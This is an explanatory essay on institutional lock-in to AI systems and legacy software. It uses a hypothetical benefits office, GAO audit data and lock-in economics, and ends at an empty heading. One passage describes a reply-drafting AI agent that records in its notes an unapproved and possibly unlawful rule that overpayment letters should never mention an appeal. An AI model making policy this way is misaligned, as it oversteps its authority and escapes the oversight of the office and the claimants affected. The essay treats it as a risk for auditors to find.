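# Keeping AI systems replaceable in institutions

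## What it means for an AI system to be replaceable

An AI system is replaceable to the extent that an institution can exchange it, change one part of it, or remove it altogether quickly, cheaply and safely while the work goes on. Large institutions such as tax authorities and banks arrange their daily work around software and often still run it decades later, long after their managers would have preferred something else. They are now using AI for the same kind of work, mostly in the form of large language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to read and write it. Suppliers replace these models with newer ones within months.

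Software engineers use the word more narrowly. ISO/IEC 25010:2023, the international standard for software quality, defines replaceability as a new product's ability to take the place of another specified product for the same purpose in the same environment. arc42, a reference site for software architects, distinguishes this from portability, where the product stays and the platform beneath it changes, and from interchangeability, where one component changes and the rest of the product stays. The wider sense also covers what it would take for an institution to remove all or part of a system it already has, sometimes with nothing to put in its place.

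### Legacy systems, entrenchment and lock-in

A legacy system is one that an institution still uses although it is out of support, hard to change, too costly or too risky by the institution's own standards. Age does not come into it directly. The UK government's *Updated Definition of Legacy IT*, of August 2026, deliberately centres on burden and risk, and classes a system as legacy if it crosses the unacceptable threshold on any one of seven criteria:

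1. The supplier no longer supports it.
2. The contracts or licences needed to run it have lapsed, with no suitable arrangement to follow.
3. Too few people in the organisation know how to maintain it.
4. It does not meet current needs or cannot adapt to future ones.
5. Its hardware is outdated, too small or prone to failure.
6. It falls short of minimum cyber security standards.
7. It relies on another system that is itself legacy.

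An earlier UK scheme, the *Guidance on the Legacy IT Risk Assessment Framework*, scored systems on likelihood and impact. The new scheme sorts them into "accepted", "action-required" (will become legacy within twelve months if nobody acts) and "legacy". The thresholds depend on how much risk the owner will tolerate.

Read literally, this definition can apply to AI systems that are still new. A tool built on a language model that the supplier will withdraw next spring is already "action-required", even if the tool went live last month. Under the seventh criterion, a new AI tool that depends on a legacy database may be legacy on the day it launches.

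American agencies have no common definition of a legacy system. For *Agencies Need to Plan for Modernizing Critical Decades-Old Legacy Systems* (2025), the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, asked agencies how they identify these systems. The Department of Defense calls a system legacy when it plans to retire it within three years. NASA considers how critical the system is, how obsolete it is, what it costs to run and whether it can meet security standards. Some agencies had no standard definition. The Defense test is nearly the opposite of the British one, because a system with no retirement date is not legacy, however decrepit it is. Counts of legacy systems from different governments, or even different departments, are therefore hard to compare.

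A system becomes hard to replace through entrenchment, the process by which work, data, rules and skills grow around it until removing it is slow, costly or dangerous. The term comes from David Collingridge, who wrote about the social control of technology from the late 1970s. Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* describes the dilemma he saw. Early on, people can still change a technology but do not know enough about its harms to justify doing so; by the time they do know, "control has become costly and slow". An office choosing an AI tool is at the early stage. It can pick any supplier and any design, but has almost no experience of its own to guide the choice.

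Lock-in is the state at the end of the process, in which the institution keeps a system or supplier that it would not choose if it were starting again, because leaving costs too much. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a paper on gradual scenarios of AI risk, instead uses the term for the process itself, and attributes it less to technical superiority than to coordination, sunk costs, organisational routines, governance arrangements and sometimes small accidents. Most of these causes are features of the institution, so an engineer inspecting the software would miss them.

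Economists call what keeps a locked-in institution in place its switching cost. Klemperer (2005), in *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, says a switching cost arises whenever a buyer makes an investment specific to its current seller, such as learning a software package, that it would have to duplicate for a new one. Here the term covers everything spent or lost in moving to another system, including staff time, errors and delay, because an agency that wrote its own system has no seller to leave and can be just as stuck. A high switching cost does not by itself amount to lock-in, since an institution may be satisfied with its supplier and willing to choose it again. Such an institution should still care about switching costs because, as Farrell and Klemperer point out in *Co-ordination and Lock-in*, lock-in hinders customers from changing suppliers when one becomes less efficient than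 another, whether or not anyone could have predicted it.

### The layers of a deployed system

A hypothetical benefits office receives several thousand letters a day. People write to report a new address, send medical evidence, dispute a decision or say that they have no money for food. Clerks used to open and read each letter and carry it to the right team. Now a scanner turns the letters into text, and a language model from a commercial supplier assigns each letter to a team's queue. A contractor built the software that connects these steps. Most of the clerks who sorted the letters have moved to other jobs.

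The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has a real system like this, the *Whitemail Insights and Vulnerability Scanner*, which it described publicly in November 2025. The system reads about 25,000 scanned letters a day. It flags writers who may need urgent help, such as those who mention self-harm or domestic abuse, and labels the other letters by theme. Staff check what it flags, and it makes no decisions about benefits.

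Replacing the AI in such an office can involve several parts. The technical part alone has at least two pieces, and the vocabulary for them is muddled. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) screened 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents and found the boundary between "model" and "system" ambiguous in many of them. It proposes a workable distinction, in which a model consists of trained parameters (the numbers set by training) and an architecture (the structure in which they operate), and a system is the model plus other components, including an interface that handles inputs and outputs. Only the system can receive a letter or put it in a queue. Around the system are further layers that are not software, and any of them can be the one that is hard to replace.

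Checking that a new model sorts letters as well as the old one takes much longer than switching to it. The office's code names a model each time it sends a letter to the supplier, and changing that name may take a minute, which makes the model look like the easiest layer to change. As arc42 notes, an alternative model can accept the same requests and still behave differently, so the office can establish that it is equivalent only by running it on test cases. The office's acceptance tests are a set of letters with agreed correct queues, which the office owns and any successor must pass. A better average score is not enough, because the successor may missort some letters that the old model sorted correctly. Research papers call each of these new errors a negative flip, and the teams downstream are not in the habit of looking for them.

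Surrounding software turns a model into a working system. It includes the prompts (the written instructions sent with each letter), the data connections, the checks and the code. Much of it is tailored to one model. DWP's tool uses BART, a model from Facebook AI, which converts each label into a statement about the letter and estimates the probability that the text supports it. The developers adjusted the synonyms for each label, and the confidence level at which a label counts, using at least 15 synthetic documents per theme, some public examples and two redacted real letters. After launch, staff reviewed the output daily and the team adjusted the thresholds further. Another model would produce different probabilities for the same letters, so the team would have to redo most of that tuning. Other pieces, such as the software that reads handwriting or removes personal details, could stay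 unchanged, provided the interface (the agreed form in which parts of the system exchange requests and results) stays the same.

The office also holds scanned letters, the label each one received, and the corrections that staff made. To replace the store that holds these records, it must export everything in a form the next system can read, and keep the reference numbers that tie each letter to a claimant's file. A less obvious difficulty is that DWP uses its labels to track trends in what people write about, so a successor with different categories would break the series. A dependency is anything that would stop working or change its behaviour if someone altered or removed the system, so a monthly statistics table can be a dependency, just as a piece of code can.

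The workflow is the order in which people and machines handle a letter. At DWP an analytics team goes through the daily list of possibly vulnerable people before passing it to the teams that deal with each benefit. The imagined office has gone further and organised its teams, shifts and deadlines around the queues. A new system that produced, say, a ranked list instead of queues might sort better, but the office would still have to rewrite its procedures and perhaps reorganise its teams.

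Unlike with the other layers, the office cannot buy a ready-made replacement for staff skills. It needs people who can judge whether a letter is in the right queue, people who can maintain the software, and, as a fallback, people who can sort by hand if the system stops. DWP introduced its tool as an additional service and left the existing casework processes in place, so it could switch the tool off and be roughly where it was before. In the imagined office, the clerks have left the mailroom. Nobody would notice the missing skill until the system failed, and rebuilding it would mean recruiting and training people.

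Replaceability also depends on contracts and legal approvals. Developers mainly from Accenture built DWP's tool, and Amazon Web Services hosts it. Before relying on it, the department carried out a data protection impact assessment, an equality analysis and a security review, and the Government Internal Audit Agency provided an external assessment. These documents describe a particular arrangement, so if the office changes supplier, it has to run a procurement and someone must decide which assessments still hold and which to redo. An exit plan is a written, costed procedure for all this, prepared in advance.

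These layers take different amounts of time to replace, and being able to replace one is little evidence that the others can be replaced. The office might be able to change models every month and still be locked in to the only contractor who understands the code.

### Four occasions for replacement

Sometimes an office replaces a system because a better one has appeared. This is the most comfortable occasion for replacement and the easiest to put off. The office can choose when to switch, and because the old system still works, it can use parallel running, which means operating both systems on the same letters and comparing the results before relying on the new one. The cut-over, when live work passes from the old system to the new one, can wait until everyone is satisfied with the comparison.

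An institution has less control over the timing of a replacement when the supplier retires a model, because calls to that model then fail. According to endoflife.date, a site that tracks how long software stays supported, the AI company Anthropic fully supports its active models, keeps deprecated models available only to existing users and sets a retirement date for them, and makes retired models unavailable. Anthropic explains in *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* that it retires models because keeping old ones publicly available is costly and complex. Retirement also affects people who never dealt with the supplier. Make, whose software lets people link online services into automatic workflows, warned its customers in *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* that any workflow using Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4 would fail after that date.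 The benefits office could be in the same position through its contractor, and might not know which model it uses until the warning arrives. It can still run the old and new models in parallel, but only until the retirement date.

A fault or misbehaviour may leave no time to prepare a replacement. If the office discovers that the system has been sending requests for emergency money to the change-of-address queue, it may have to stop using the system that afternoon, with no successor tested. It also has to work out which layer is at fault, because that determines what needs replacing. Sun and colleagues discuss two cases that illustrate this. A Chinese court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chat application, of producing obscene material, and located the fault in the system they had built, not in the underlying model. In Italy in 2023, the data protection authority barred ChatGPT over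 the personal data used to train its model, then let it return once OpenAI had added disclosures. This remedy changed the service, but the data may well have remained embedded in the model. A new model will not help the office if the prompt never mentioned emergency payments, and a new prompt may only hide the problem if the model misreads a certain kind of letter.

Finally, the relationship with the supplier may end, even if the system is working perfectly. The cause may be an expired contract, a bankruptcy or a quarrel, and arc42 adds legal and geopolitical causes. When a model is retired, the same company usually offers a successor under the same contract. But one supplier often provides several layers, so an office that loses its supplier can lose the model, the hosting, the surrounding software and the people who understood it at the same time. The office may then have no old system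 left to compare a new one against.

### How long systems last and how long models stay current

Institutional systems and AI models age on very different timescales. The eleven federal systems that GAO judged most in need of modernisation were between about 23 and 60 years old. These are extreme cases, since agencies nominated their worst systems and age counted towards the score, but they show how long an institution can keep using a system it means to replace.

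An October 2025 copy of Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists the model Claude Opus 3 with a version name dated February 29, 2024, and a retirement date of January 5, 2026. Anthropic retired it that day, about 22 months after the date in its name. If the benefits office kept its letter-sorting system for 23 years, the age of the youngest system on GAO's list, and each model lasted as long as Claude Opus 3, the office would go through twelve or thirteen models. Over 60 years, it would go through more than thirty. In the current version of *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises to keep Claude Fable 5.2, released on November 9, 2026, for only a year. Models also go out of date before they are retired. For example, the earliest possible retirement dates of Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 all fall within five months of one another.

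An institution that runs its own copy of a model can keep using it after the supplier retires it. DWP does something like this by hosting BART on a platform with no internet connection. BART dates from 2019 and was still in use in November 2025. DWP reports stable performance, and a six-year-old model may sort letters well enough, but the department has no supplier's deadline to prompt it to check.

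## Finding what holds a system in place

Before the benefits office can safely replace its letter-sorter, or even just the model inside it, someone has to know what has come to depend on the system. Probably nobody has kept a list, but an auditor can put together most of one by asking the right questions. Many of the dependencies are the same kinds that make a payroll program or a tax database hard to replace. Researchers have studied those for fifty years, so they come first here, followed by the ones specific to AI.

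### Undocumented behaviour and unwritten rules

According to Hyrum's law, once a software interface has enough users, somebody will depend on each of its observable behaviours, whatever the documentation promises. The law is named after Hyrum Wright, a Google engineer who worked on the company's shared code and found that even the simplest change to a library caused failures in some distant system.

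The book *Software Engineering at Google* gives a small example involving hash tables, which store items so that a program can find them quickly but return them in no guaranteed order. Programmers who have only ever seen one order write code that depends on it, and their code fails when someone improves the table. Some programming languages now shuffle the order on purpose to prevent this, but some code now uses the shuffling as a crude source of random numbers and would break if the shuffling stopped. MaskRay's *Fighting Hyrum's Law in LLVM* (2026) describes the same problem inside a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions. When the compiler's own code relies on an order that nobody guaranteed, its output can vary from one build to the next.

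The interface in the benefits office is specified only to return a queue name for each letter. A team leader who plans the day from the top of the list may also depend, without knowing it, on the results arriving before nine, in the order of scanning, and with every unreadable letter labelled "other". An auditor needs to find out who reads the output, directly or through a copy, and what they would notice if it came later, in another order or in different words. Access logs are a better source than managers for finding out who reads it. Hyrum's law is a rule of thumb from a company with a very large codebase, whereas an office with five or six downstream systems has a fair chance of finding every reader.

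A related tie forms when the software becomes the only record of how the office does its work. Suppose a programmer once added a line of code that sends any letter mentioning a prison to a specialist team, because a court ruling had made those letters urgent. The programmer and the manager who asked for the line have since left, and the procedure manual never mentioned the rule. *Legacy technology Inertia*, a May 2026 article from the London Office of Technology and Innovation (LOTI), which works with the city's councils, describes organisations in this position. Their services follow the software's design, so they have no separate map of the service and cannot run it without the software. They cannot tell a new supplier what to build, because the only full description is the old system.

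To find unwritten rules, the auditor can take twenty recent letters and ask staff to explain from written policy, without opening the system, why each letter goes to its queue. If they answer "it just goes there", there is probably a rule in the code. Merely suspecting such rules can stop a replacement, because, as LOTI observes, an organisation that believes it has unmapped dependencies will be too afraid of what it might find to try changing anything.

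### Software that grows as people change it

Software does not wear out, but it can become harder to change. The classic account comes from Belady and Lehman (1976), in *A model of large program development*, who studied OS/360, the operating system of IBM's mainframe computers. It was about twelve years old and had gone through more than twenty releases. They proposed three laws:

1. A system in use keeps changing until its owners judge it cheaper to freeze it and build it again.
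2. Its disorder increases unless somebody does specific work to maintain or reduce it.
3. Its growth looks erratic from release to release but follows a regular trend over the long run.

Belady and Lehman acknowledged that they had no good measure of complexity. They used the share of the system's modules that programmers had to handle for each release. Their most practical finding was that releases which grew the system too fast had problems. Nearly all releases added fewer than about 400 modules, net. Of the three that added more, one was so poor that IBM had to follow it with an unplanned clean-up release. The other two were late and performed disappointingly, and after one of them the operating system split, also without planning, into at least two separate systems.

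Twenty-one sets of observations on one product are a thin basis for a law, and later research has confirmed only part of it. Herraiz, Rodriguez and colleagues (2013) reviewed four decades of work in *The Evolution of the Laws of Software Evolution*. Every study of open-source software in their main comparison supported continuing change and also continuing growth, a law that Lehman added later. Eight of the nine entries on the second law, increasing complexity, counted against it at least in part. But most of these studies measured size, on the reasoning that if a program's growth is accelerating, complexity cannot be holding its programmers back. They also looked at open-source projects, where contributors come and go freely, whereas a benefits system run by one contractor is probably closer to IBM's case. The second law also makes an exception for programs whose developers work to keep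 disorder down, and those on an active project may be doing that.

*Stabilization Without Simplification* (2026) starts from the observation that large systems rarely collapse under their own complexity. It models the burden of a system's structure separately from uncertainty, so that a system can become stable without becoming simpler. The paper does not try to establish how general this is, but it matches common experience with legacy systems. A tangled system can run without trouble for years, which makes it comfortable to keep, but anyone replacing it still has to understand the tangle. The auditor can ask how many of the last fifty changes removed or simplified something, and whether a routine change takes longer than it did five years ago.

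It also matters when somebody last upgraded each layer, and whether that person still works there. Google gives three reasons why a first upgrade is painful: the code contains more hidden assumptions, the engineers have never done one before, and several years of changes arrive at once. Each of these problems makes the others worse. An organisation that has been through this once may overestimate how hard the next upgrade will be and decide never to do another.

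### Staff, budgets and blame

The people who understand a system leave, and often they never belonged to the institution. The UK government's *State of digital government review* (2025), which drew on more than 500 leaders in 120 public organisations, found that contractors made up about 18% of digital and data staff but about 40% of what those staff cost. It warned that temporary staffing makes it harder to retain institutional knowledge. In the United States, the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets and limited government, points to COBOL, a 1959 programming language that many federal systems still use. Specialists are hard to find, and agencies struggle to keep employees who have to learn a language that does little for their careers. An auditor should ask for the name of someone who could change a sorting rule tomorrow, and of someone else who could do it if that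 person were ill. Clerks also lose the skill of sorting by hand, so the institution can no longer fall back on it.

Budgets tend to cover running old systems and starting new ones, but leave little for renewing the systems already in use. Half of the respondents to the UK government's survey said that money for repairing legacy systems frequently goes to something else. The agency that licenses British drivers and vehicles delayed modernisation because it had to divert funds to meet new policy on electric vehicles. Of the legacy systems that the government rated most dangerous, 28% had no funding for repair. Many officials said that capital money, for buying or building things, is easier to get than operating money. This is a problem for AI, which institutions mostly buy by subscription. The benefits office may find it easier to win funds for a new AI project than to pay someone each year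 to retest the model it already has. An institution can check which budget line pays for replacing the system and what happened to that line last year.

Whoever orders a replacement is responsible for it, and a failure can be traced to that person and a particular date. The harm from keeping the old system is spread over many years and many people, including claimants who have to write twice because their first letter was lost. According to LOTI, managers have every incentive to leave legacy systems alone when nobody is rewarded for fixing them and new projects attract more scrutiny. R Street draws on the economics of bureaucracy to distinguish "conservers", who protect their position and avoid risk, from "climbers", who like large and visible projects. Neither has much interest in a modest, well-timed renewal. Suppliers who earn their money from maintenance have no reason to press for one,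 and opponents of change can always cite a past disaster. The auditor might ask who has to sign off on a replacement, and whether anyone has to sign off on keeping the existing system.

One large study rejected two of these plausible and popular explanations, lock-in to a supplier and obstruction by the department that runs the computers. Bresnahan and Greenstein (1996) had data on more than half of the large-scale computer users in the United States, from the period when many were moving from mainframes to networks of smaller machines. They tested which theories predicted who would move early and who would finish. Their own account centred on "co-invention", the inventing that users have to do for themselves before a new technology is useful to them. Some IT departments may still obstruct a move, but the study is a good reason to work out what the office would have to redesign before blaming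 anyone.

*Did Installed Base Given an Incumbent Any (Measurable) Advantages* (Greenstein, 1993) found that federal agencies tended to award computer contracts to a supplier they already had, and that a new system's compatibility with their existing machines also affected the choice. A later study of mainframe users, *Lock-in and the Costs of Switching Mainframe Computer Vendors* (Greenstein, 1997), traced most of the switching cost to operating systems and application software. So much of what held these buyers in place was software they had accumulated.

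### How links add up

In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), the economist W. Brian Arthur built a simple model of how such accumulation can decide a contest between two technologies, A and B. Buyers arrive one at a time and choose one of them. A technology's value to a buyer is the merit the buyer sees in it, plus an amount *r* for every earlier buyer who chose it. Half of the buyers naturally prefer A and half prefer B.

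Suppose each buyer rates the preferred technology at 10 and the other at 8, and *r* is 1. At first, people follow their preferences. Once A is three buyers ahead, even those who prefer B do better with A, so everyone chooses A from then on. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* derives the general condition that the lead must exceed the difference in ratings divided by *r*. Which technology gains that lead depends on the chance order in which early buyers arrive. In the published version, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, Arthur (1989) concluded that an economy can lock in to a technology that is not necessarily efficient, and that ordinary taxes or subsidies will not easily dislodge it.

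The same arithmetic works inside one institution if linked processes take the place of earlier buyers:

value = own merit + *r* × number of linked processes

Suppose the office's current letter-sorter has a merit of 10, and each process linked to it adds 1 to its worth (*r* = 1). A new system has a merit of 16 but no links yet. If the current system has four links, it is worth 14 and the office should switch, but with eight links it is worth 18 and the office keeps it, even though neither system's merit has changed. The two are worth the same at six links, which is the difference in merit (16 − 10) divided by *r*. With twenty links, a new system would need a merit above 30, three times that of the current one, to justify switching. An auditor can therefore ask how many processes used the system's output a year ago, how many use it now, and who agreed to each addition.

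The office has some influence over *r*. Greenstein found that buyers partly choose how dependent they become, since those who think ahead realise that daily decisions about programming and maintenance affect the cost of leaving. If the office builds its links so that each adds only 0.5 to the value of staying, eight links bring the incumbent's value to 14, and the newcomer wins.

### When staying put is the right choice

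The office with eight links may not be making a mistake. Liebowitz and Margolis (1998), in *Path Dependence*, argue that economists are too quick to see failure when people stay with something old. An early choice may have lasting effects without doing harm. It may also turn out badly in a way that nobody could have foreseen, and by then cost more to undo than people would gain by undoing it. People regret such a choice, but keeping it is not inefficient. Liebowitz and Margolis call a choice inefficient only when a better arrangement exists, is feasible and would repay the full cost of switching, and people still fail to adopt it (or failed to when they had the chance). They found no good example of such inefficiency in private markets.

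The standard examples of lock-in looked weak when examined. The Dvorak keyboard is reputed to be better than the ordinary one, but much of the evidence comes from its inventor, August Dvorak, who also supervised the US Navy study that favoured it. VHS video recorders beat Betamax, which had a two-year head start, apparently because VHS tapes could hold a whole film.

Liebowitz and Margolis also criticized a table from Arthur's 1989 paper. In it, technology A is worth 10 to the first buyer and gains 1 with every ten adopters, while B starts at 4 and gains 3. Everyone picks A, although with a hundred adopters B would be worth 34 and A only 20. They reply that B's owner could pay people to adopt it early, and that buyers who expected a crowd would choose B from the start. Arthur had deliberately left both possibilities out of the 1983 model to keep it simple. In the 1989 paper, however, he found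 that rational expectations about what others will choose can make lock-in worse.

For the benefits office, the disagreement is about how much of a burden it would be to move the links. If the office moved all eight processes to the newcomer, and each added 1 there too, the new system would be worth 24 compared with 18 for the old one, a gain of 6. If the burden of moving, counting staff time, errors and delay, is more than 6 in the same units, the office is right to stay, even though it would not choose the old system if it were starting afresh. If the burden is 2 and the office still does nothing, something is wrong with the way it decides. R Street cites an agency that paid an extra $112 million for Microsoft Office when it could have switched to Google Workspace, and counts this as a cost of lock-in. Whether that is right depends on what it would have cost to retrain the staff and convert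 the documents.

The objection is strongest when whoever decides also bears the costs of both options, knows roughly what they are, and is free to act. A company spending its own money comes fairly close. A public office often does not, because claimants and future budgets bear much of the cost of an old system, and because nobody has counted the links, so any figure for moving them is a guess. Liebowitz and Margolis are more cautious outside markets, since their optimism rests on someone being able to profit from a better arrangement. They concede that government has no complete equivalent of the entrepreneur who gets rich by selling one. But unlike the scattered buyers in Arthur's model, an institution is a single large user and can move all its processes together without waiting for anyone else. So the auditor should ask what it would cost to move everything, who worked out the figure,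 and when, though in many offices nobody will have worked it out.

### Ties that come with AI

Prompts tend to start short and grow. Staff at the benefits office notice that the model sends letters about a death in the family to the wrong queue, so they add a sentence to the prompt and check that the problem has gone. After two years the prompt has sixty sentences, and many of them correct behaviour specific to one model. Successive models measurably differ in behaviour, so a successor may not need the correction, or may follow it too literally and send every letter that mentions a funeral to the bereavement team. Hyrum's law applies especially strongly here because suppliers promise very little about how a language model will treat any given letter, so the office relies almost entirely on behaviour it has observed. For each sentence in the prompt, the auditor should ask which letter led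 someone to add it, and whether the office still has that letter.

Editing the prompt also risks disrupting something else. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley et al., 2015), a paper from Google, describes this kind of problem in earlier models. Models at that time typically made predictions from many separate inputs, such as a customer's age, location and past purchases. If the pattern of values in one input changed, the weight that the model gave to all the others could change too. Adding or removing an input could have the same effect. The paper calls this the CACE principle, for "Changing Anything Changes Everything", and it meant that engineers could not improve one part of a model in isolation.

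Companies usually trained those models themselves on their own data. The benefits office calls a supplier's model and does not retrain it, so editing the prompt does not change the model's trained parameters. But the model reads the whole prompt at once, so a new sentence about bereavement can affect how it sorts a letter about debt. After the last edit, did anyone recheck the queues it was not meant to change?

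Some data is useful only with one model. An office may fine-tune a model, which means training it further on the office's own examples. This changes only that model, so when the supplier retires it, the office has to repeat the training on a successor, which it can do only if it has kept the examples. The office could also use embeddings to find earlier letters on the same subject. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Numbers from different models generally can't be compared directly, so changing the embedding model means processing the whole archive again. At 4,000 letters a working day, five years of letters comes to about five million. The computing may well be cheap, but the office also has to reset the score at which two letters count as similar, and it can do none of this if it has deleted the letters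 and kept only the numbers. The auditor should check that the office holds the original texts and training examples in storage it controls.

AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps using tools such as databases, often keep notes from one task to the next. Suppose the office adds an agent that drafts replies to claimants. After some months its notes record that one doctor's surgery always sends its evidence in two envelopes, and that letters about overpayments should never mention an appeal. The first note is useful, but the second is a policy that nobody approved, and it may be unlawful. It resembles a rule that exists only in the code, except that no programmer wrote it. An auditor should ask to see the notes. If they are plain text in the office's own files, a manager can read them and a successor system can use them. The office may lose them when it leaves the supplier if they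 are in a private format on the supplier's servers.

A system's output can also become its input. The Google team listed hidden feedback loops among the risks of machine learning, along with "undeclared consumers", meaning other systems that use a model's output without the model's owner knowing. In the benefits office, last year's labels are an obvious source of tuning examples and test letters for next year's model. If nobody has checked those labels, a successor will lose marks for correctly sorting letters that the old model got wrong, and the office may reject it as a result. The auditor needs to know whether a member of staff or the old model decided the correct queue for each test letter.

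People can also become attached to a model. In August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. After strong protests from users, it restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers within days. OpenAI said it did this because some subscribers needed more time to move their work to another model and preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style. When it withdrew the model from ChatGPT again in February 2026, users protested again. OpenAI said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day, but in a service with hundreds of millions of users, that can be hundreds of thousands of people. Few people will become attached to a system that sorts letters, but caseworkers who consult an assistant all day might. A manager planning to replace that assistant should find out whether they would lose working methods, which the office can rebuild, or something more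 like company.

*The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) extends Arthur's idea of lock-in to the choice between accepting an AI system's work and checking it. In this model, people keep delegating as long as enough of the results satisfy them and change their approach after too many errors, which is reasonable for each person. Hila then considers groups in which people act separately, copy those around them, or follow norms set by an institution. Without communication or institutional safeguards, the outcome is a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone does what is individually best but all end up worse off because shared standards of knowledge decline. Hila expects such states to be stable only for a time, and argues that institutional norms can improve them.

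The argument is theoretical, but it could plausibly apply to the benefits office. A caseworker who checks every label gets through fewer letters than a colleague who checks none. After a year or two, managers set targets and staffing on the assumption that hardly anyone checks. The office then depends on the AI in a way that inspecting the software would not reveal, and it could not even restore its own checks without missing its targets. An auditor can detect this by asking whether the team would still meet its targets if everyone followed the written procedure.

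### Ties that AI loosens

AI also weakens some of the older ties, because a rule in a prompt is written in plain language. If the line about prison letters had been in the prompt instead of the contractor's code, any manager could have found it, questioned it and given it to another model. A prompt is far easier to read than forty-year-old COBOL, though it is only a partial record, since the model fills gaps in the instructions in its own way.

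Several companies also sell models that could sort letters about equally well and that accept requests in broadly similar forms. The mainframe buyers in Greenstein's study had much less freedom, because their applications ran on one supplier's operating system. Frequent model retirements may even help, by giving the office regular practice at switching. Google's warning about the first upgrade applies to organisations that can put upgrades off for years, which an office that rents its model cannot do.

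AI can also help find dependencies. LOTI suggests using agents to map them, manage contracts and help teams describe their own services. It also says that agents working directly on databases could replace much of today's software, including the screens and the processing behind them, but it gives no working example. If that happened, a council could drop a lot of old code, but it would still need the rules in that code, which would most likely move into the agents' prompts and notes.

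The connection LOTI has in mind is the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking AI models to data and tools. A data connection that follows this standard works with models from several suppliers. The protocol came from Anthropic near the end of 2024, and within a year the big AI suppliers had taken it up, according to *Agentic AI* (Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck, 2026). It now belongs to a foundation whose governing board consists of platform providers, and organisations representing users or the public have no formal standing there.

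Gamba and colleagues worry about this because of what happened to ad blockers in Google's Chrome browser. Google replaced the flexible interface the blockers used with a more limited one, citing security and performance, and people who wanted a blocker's full version had to change browsers. A shared standard can reduce dependence on any one supplier while making everyone dependent on whoever controls the standard. Gamba and colleagues think the protocol is still young enough for outsiders to influence. For now the benefits office gains more from the protocol than it risks, but its auditor should ask which connections rely on the protocol and who in the office would hear about a change to it.

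### An inventory for the benefits office

An auditor who asked the imagined benefits office these questions might produce the list below. The last column names who would have to act before the office could replace the model or the whole system, and only a few of the entries are work for a programmer.

| What is attached to the system | What the auditor finds | What a replacement would upset | Who has to do what |
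|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly statistics | An analyst's spreadsheet copies the queue names every night, and the contractor has never heard of it | The published series on why people write in | The analyst matches old categories to new ones |
| Prison letters | The rule exists only in the contractor's code | Urgent letters would join the general queue | The team manager confirms the rule and writes it down |
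| Sorting code | Two of the last fifty changes removed anything | Nobody can predict the effect of larger changes | The contractor deletes unused rules and documents the rest |
| Knowledge of the code | One employee of the contractor understands it | Work would stop if that person left | The contractor trains a second person, and the office keeps its own copy of the notes |
| Money for renewal | The budget covers running costs only | The office could not pay for testing a successor | The finance director creates a yearly budget line |
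| Responsibility | A director must approve a replacement, but nobody has to approve keeping the old system | The decision would drift | The director signs a yearly decision to keep or replace |
| Prompt | Sixty sentences, of which staff can explain twenty-two | Corrections for the old model could mislead a new one | Staff find the letters behind each sentence and add them to the acceptance tests |
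| Search over old letters | Five million embeddings from one model, with the original texts still on file | Search would fail until the office had processed every letter again | The contractor estimates the time and cost, and the records manager protects the texts from deletion |
| Reply-drafting agent | Its notes are on the supplier's servers and include a rule about appeals that nobody approved | The office would lose the useful notes along with the bad ones | The supplier exports the notes, and a lawyer and a caseworker review them |
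| Test letters | The old model chose the "correct" queue for two-thirds of them | A better model could fail the test | Experienced clerks label the letters again |
| Staffing and targets | The team meets its targets only by skipping most checks | Even a short period of careful checking would create a backlog | The operations manager resets the targets and plans extra staff for the change |

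## What government systems show about age, cost and failed replacement

Many agencies could produce an inventory like the benefits office's. Governments publish more than companies do about the systems they cannot get rid of, because auditors and legislators require them to. But auditors look for problems, and the projects that become famous are usually the ones that went wrong, so the public record is better evidence of how replacements fail than of how often they fail.

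### Eleven systems out of 69

For its July 2025 audit, GAO asked 24 large federal agencies to name the three legacy systems they most needed to modernise. Two said they had none, and the others named 69 systems between them. GAO scored each system out of 100, using 16 attributes. The system's age, the age of its oldest hardware, known security weaknesses and official "high value asset" status could each add ten points. The other twelve attributes, which included an expired warranty, an old programming language, the number of users and the annual running cost, could each add as many as five. The eleven worst systems scored between 51 and 60, and the rest between 9 and 48.

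A system gets a higher score if it is critical, expensive and widely used, but none of the 16 attributes measures how often it breaks down or produces a wrong result. The scores are a reasonable guide to where to spend money first, but not evidence that the systems do their jobs badly.

The older systems among the eleven were also not always in worse condition. The Treasury's two tax-processing systems were 59 and 51 years old and written partly in COBOL, but their hardware was no more than a year old, suppliers still supported all of it, and the Treasury knew of no security weakness that only modernisation could fix. The youngest of the eleven, which helps to run dams and power plants, was 23 years old, as was its hardware, and it had no supplier support. Among the rest of the 69, agencies had nominated some systems that were only three or four years old.

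GAO expects a modernisation plan to contain milestones, a description of the work, and a decision about what will happen to the old system. Only three of the eleven systems had a plan with all of these. Six had partial plans, and two, at the Departments of Defense and Energy, had none. Defense had written a plan in 2015 for its 60-year-old contract management system but never found the money to carry it out. Agencies had already started work on seven of the eight systems that lacked a complete plan.

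GAO's follow-up on ten critical systems suggests that modernisation plans don't achieve much by themselves, although GAO argues that complete plans make overruns and failures less likely. Most of the ten lacked complete plans when GAO identified them in 2019. The agencies had written the missing plans by April 2024, but by February 2025 they had finished modernising three of the systems. The Department of Health and Human Services expects to finish modernising its system in 2035, and the Department of Homeland Security does not intend to set a date. GAO has asked Congress to make plans compulsory but had recorded no legislation as of February 2026.

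The ten came from a longer list of 65 systems. Agencies had finished modernising 28 of the 65, and 17 of the 65, or parts of them, appeared again among the 69 in 2025. Agencies had finished 3 of the ten worst systems (30%) and 25 of the other 55 (45%). These numbers are small, but one would expect a list of the worst systems to include those that are hardest to replace, so treating the ten as typical of government software would be too pessimistic. On the other hand, agencies themselves reported which projects were complete, and a "modernisation" can mean renovating an old system instead of replacing it.

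### What the 80% figure measures

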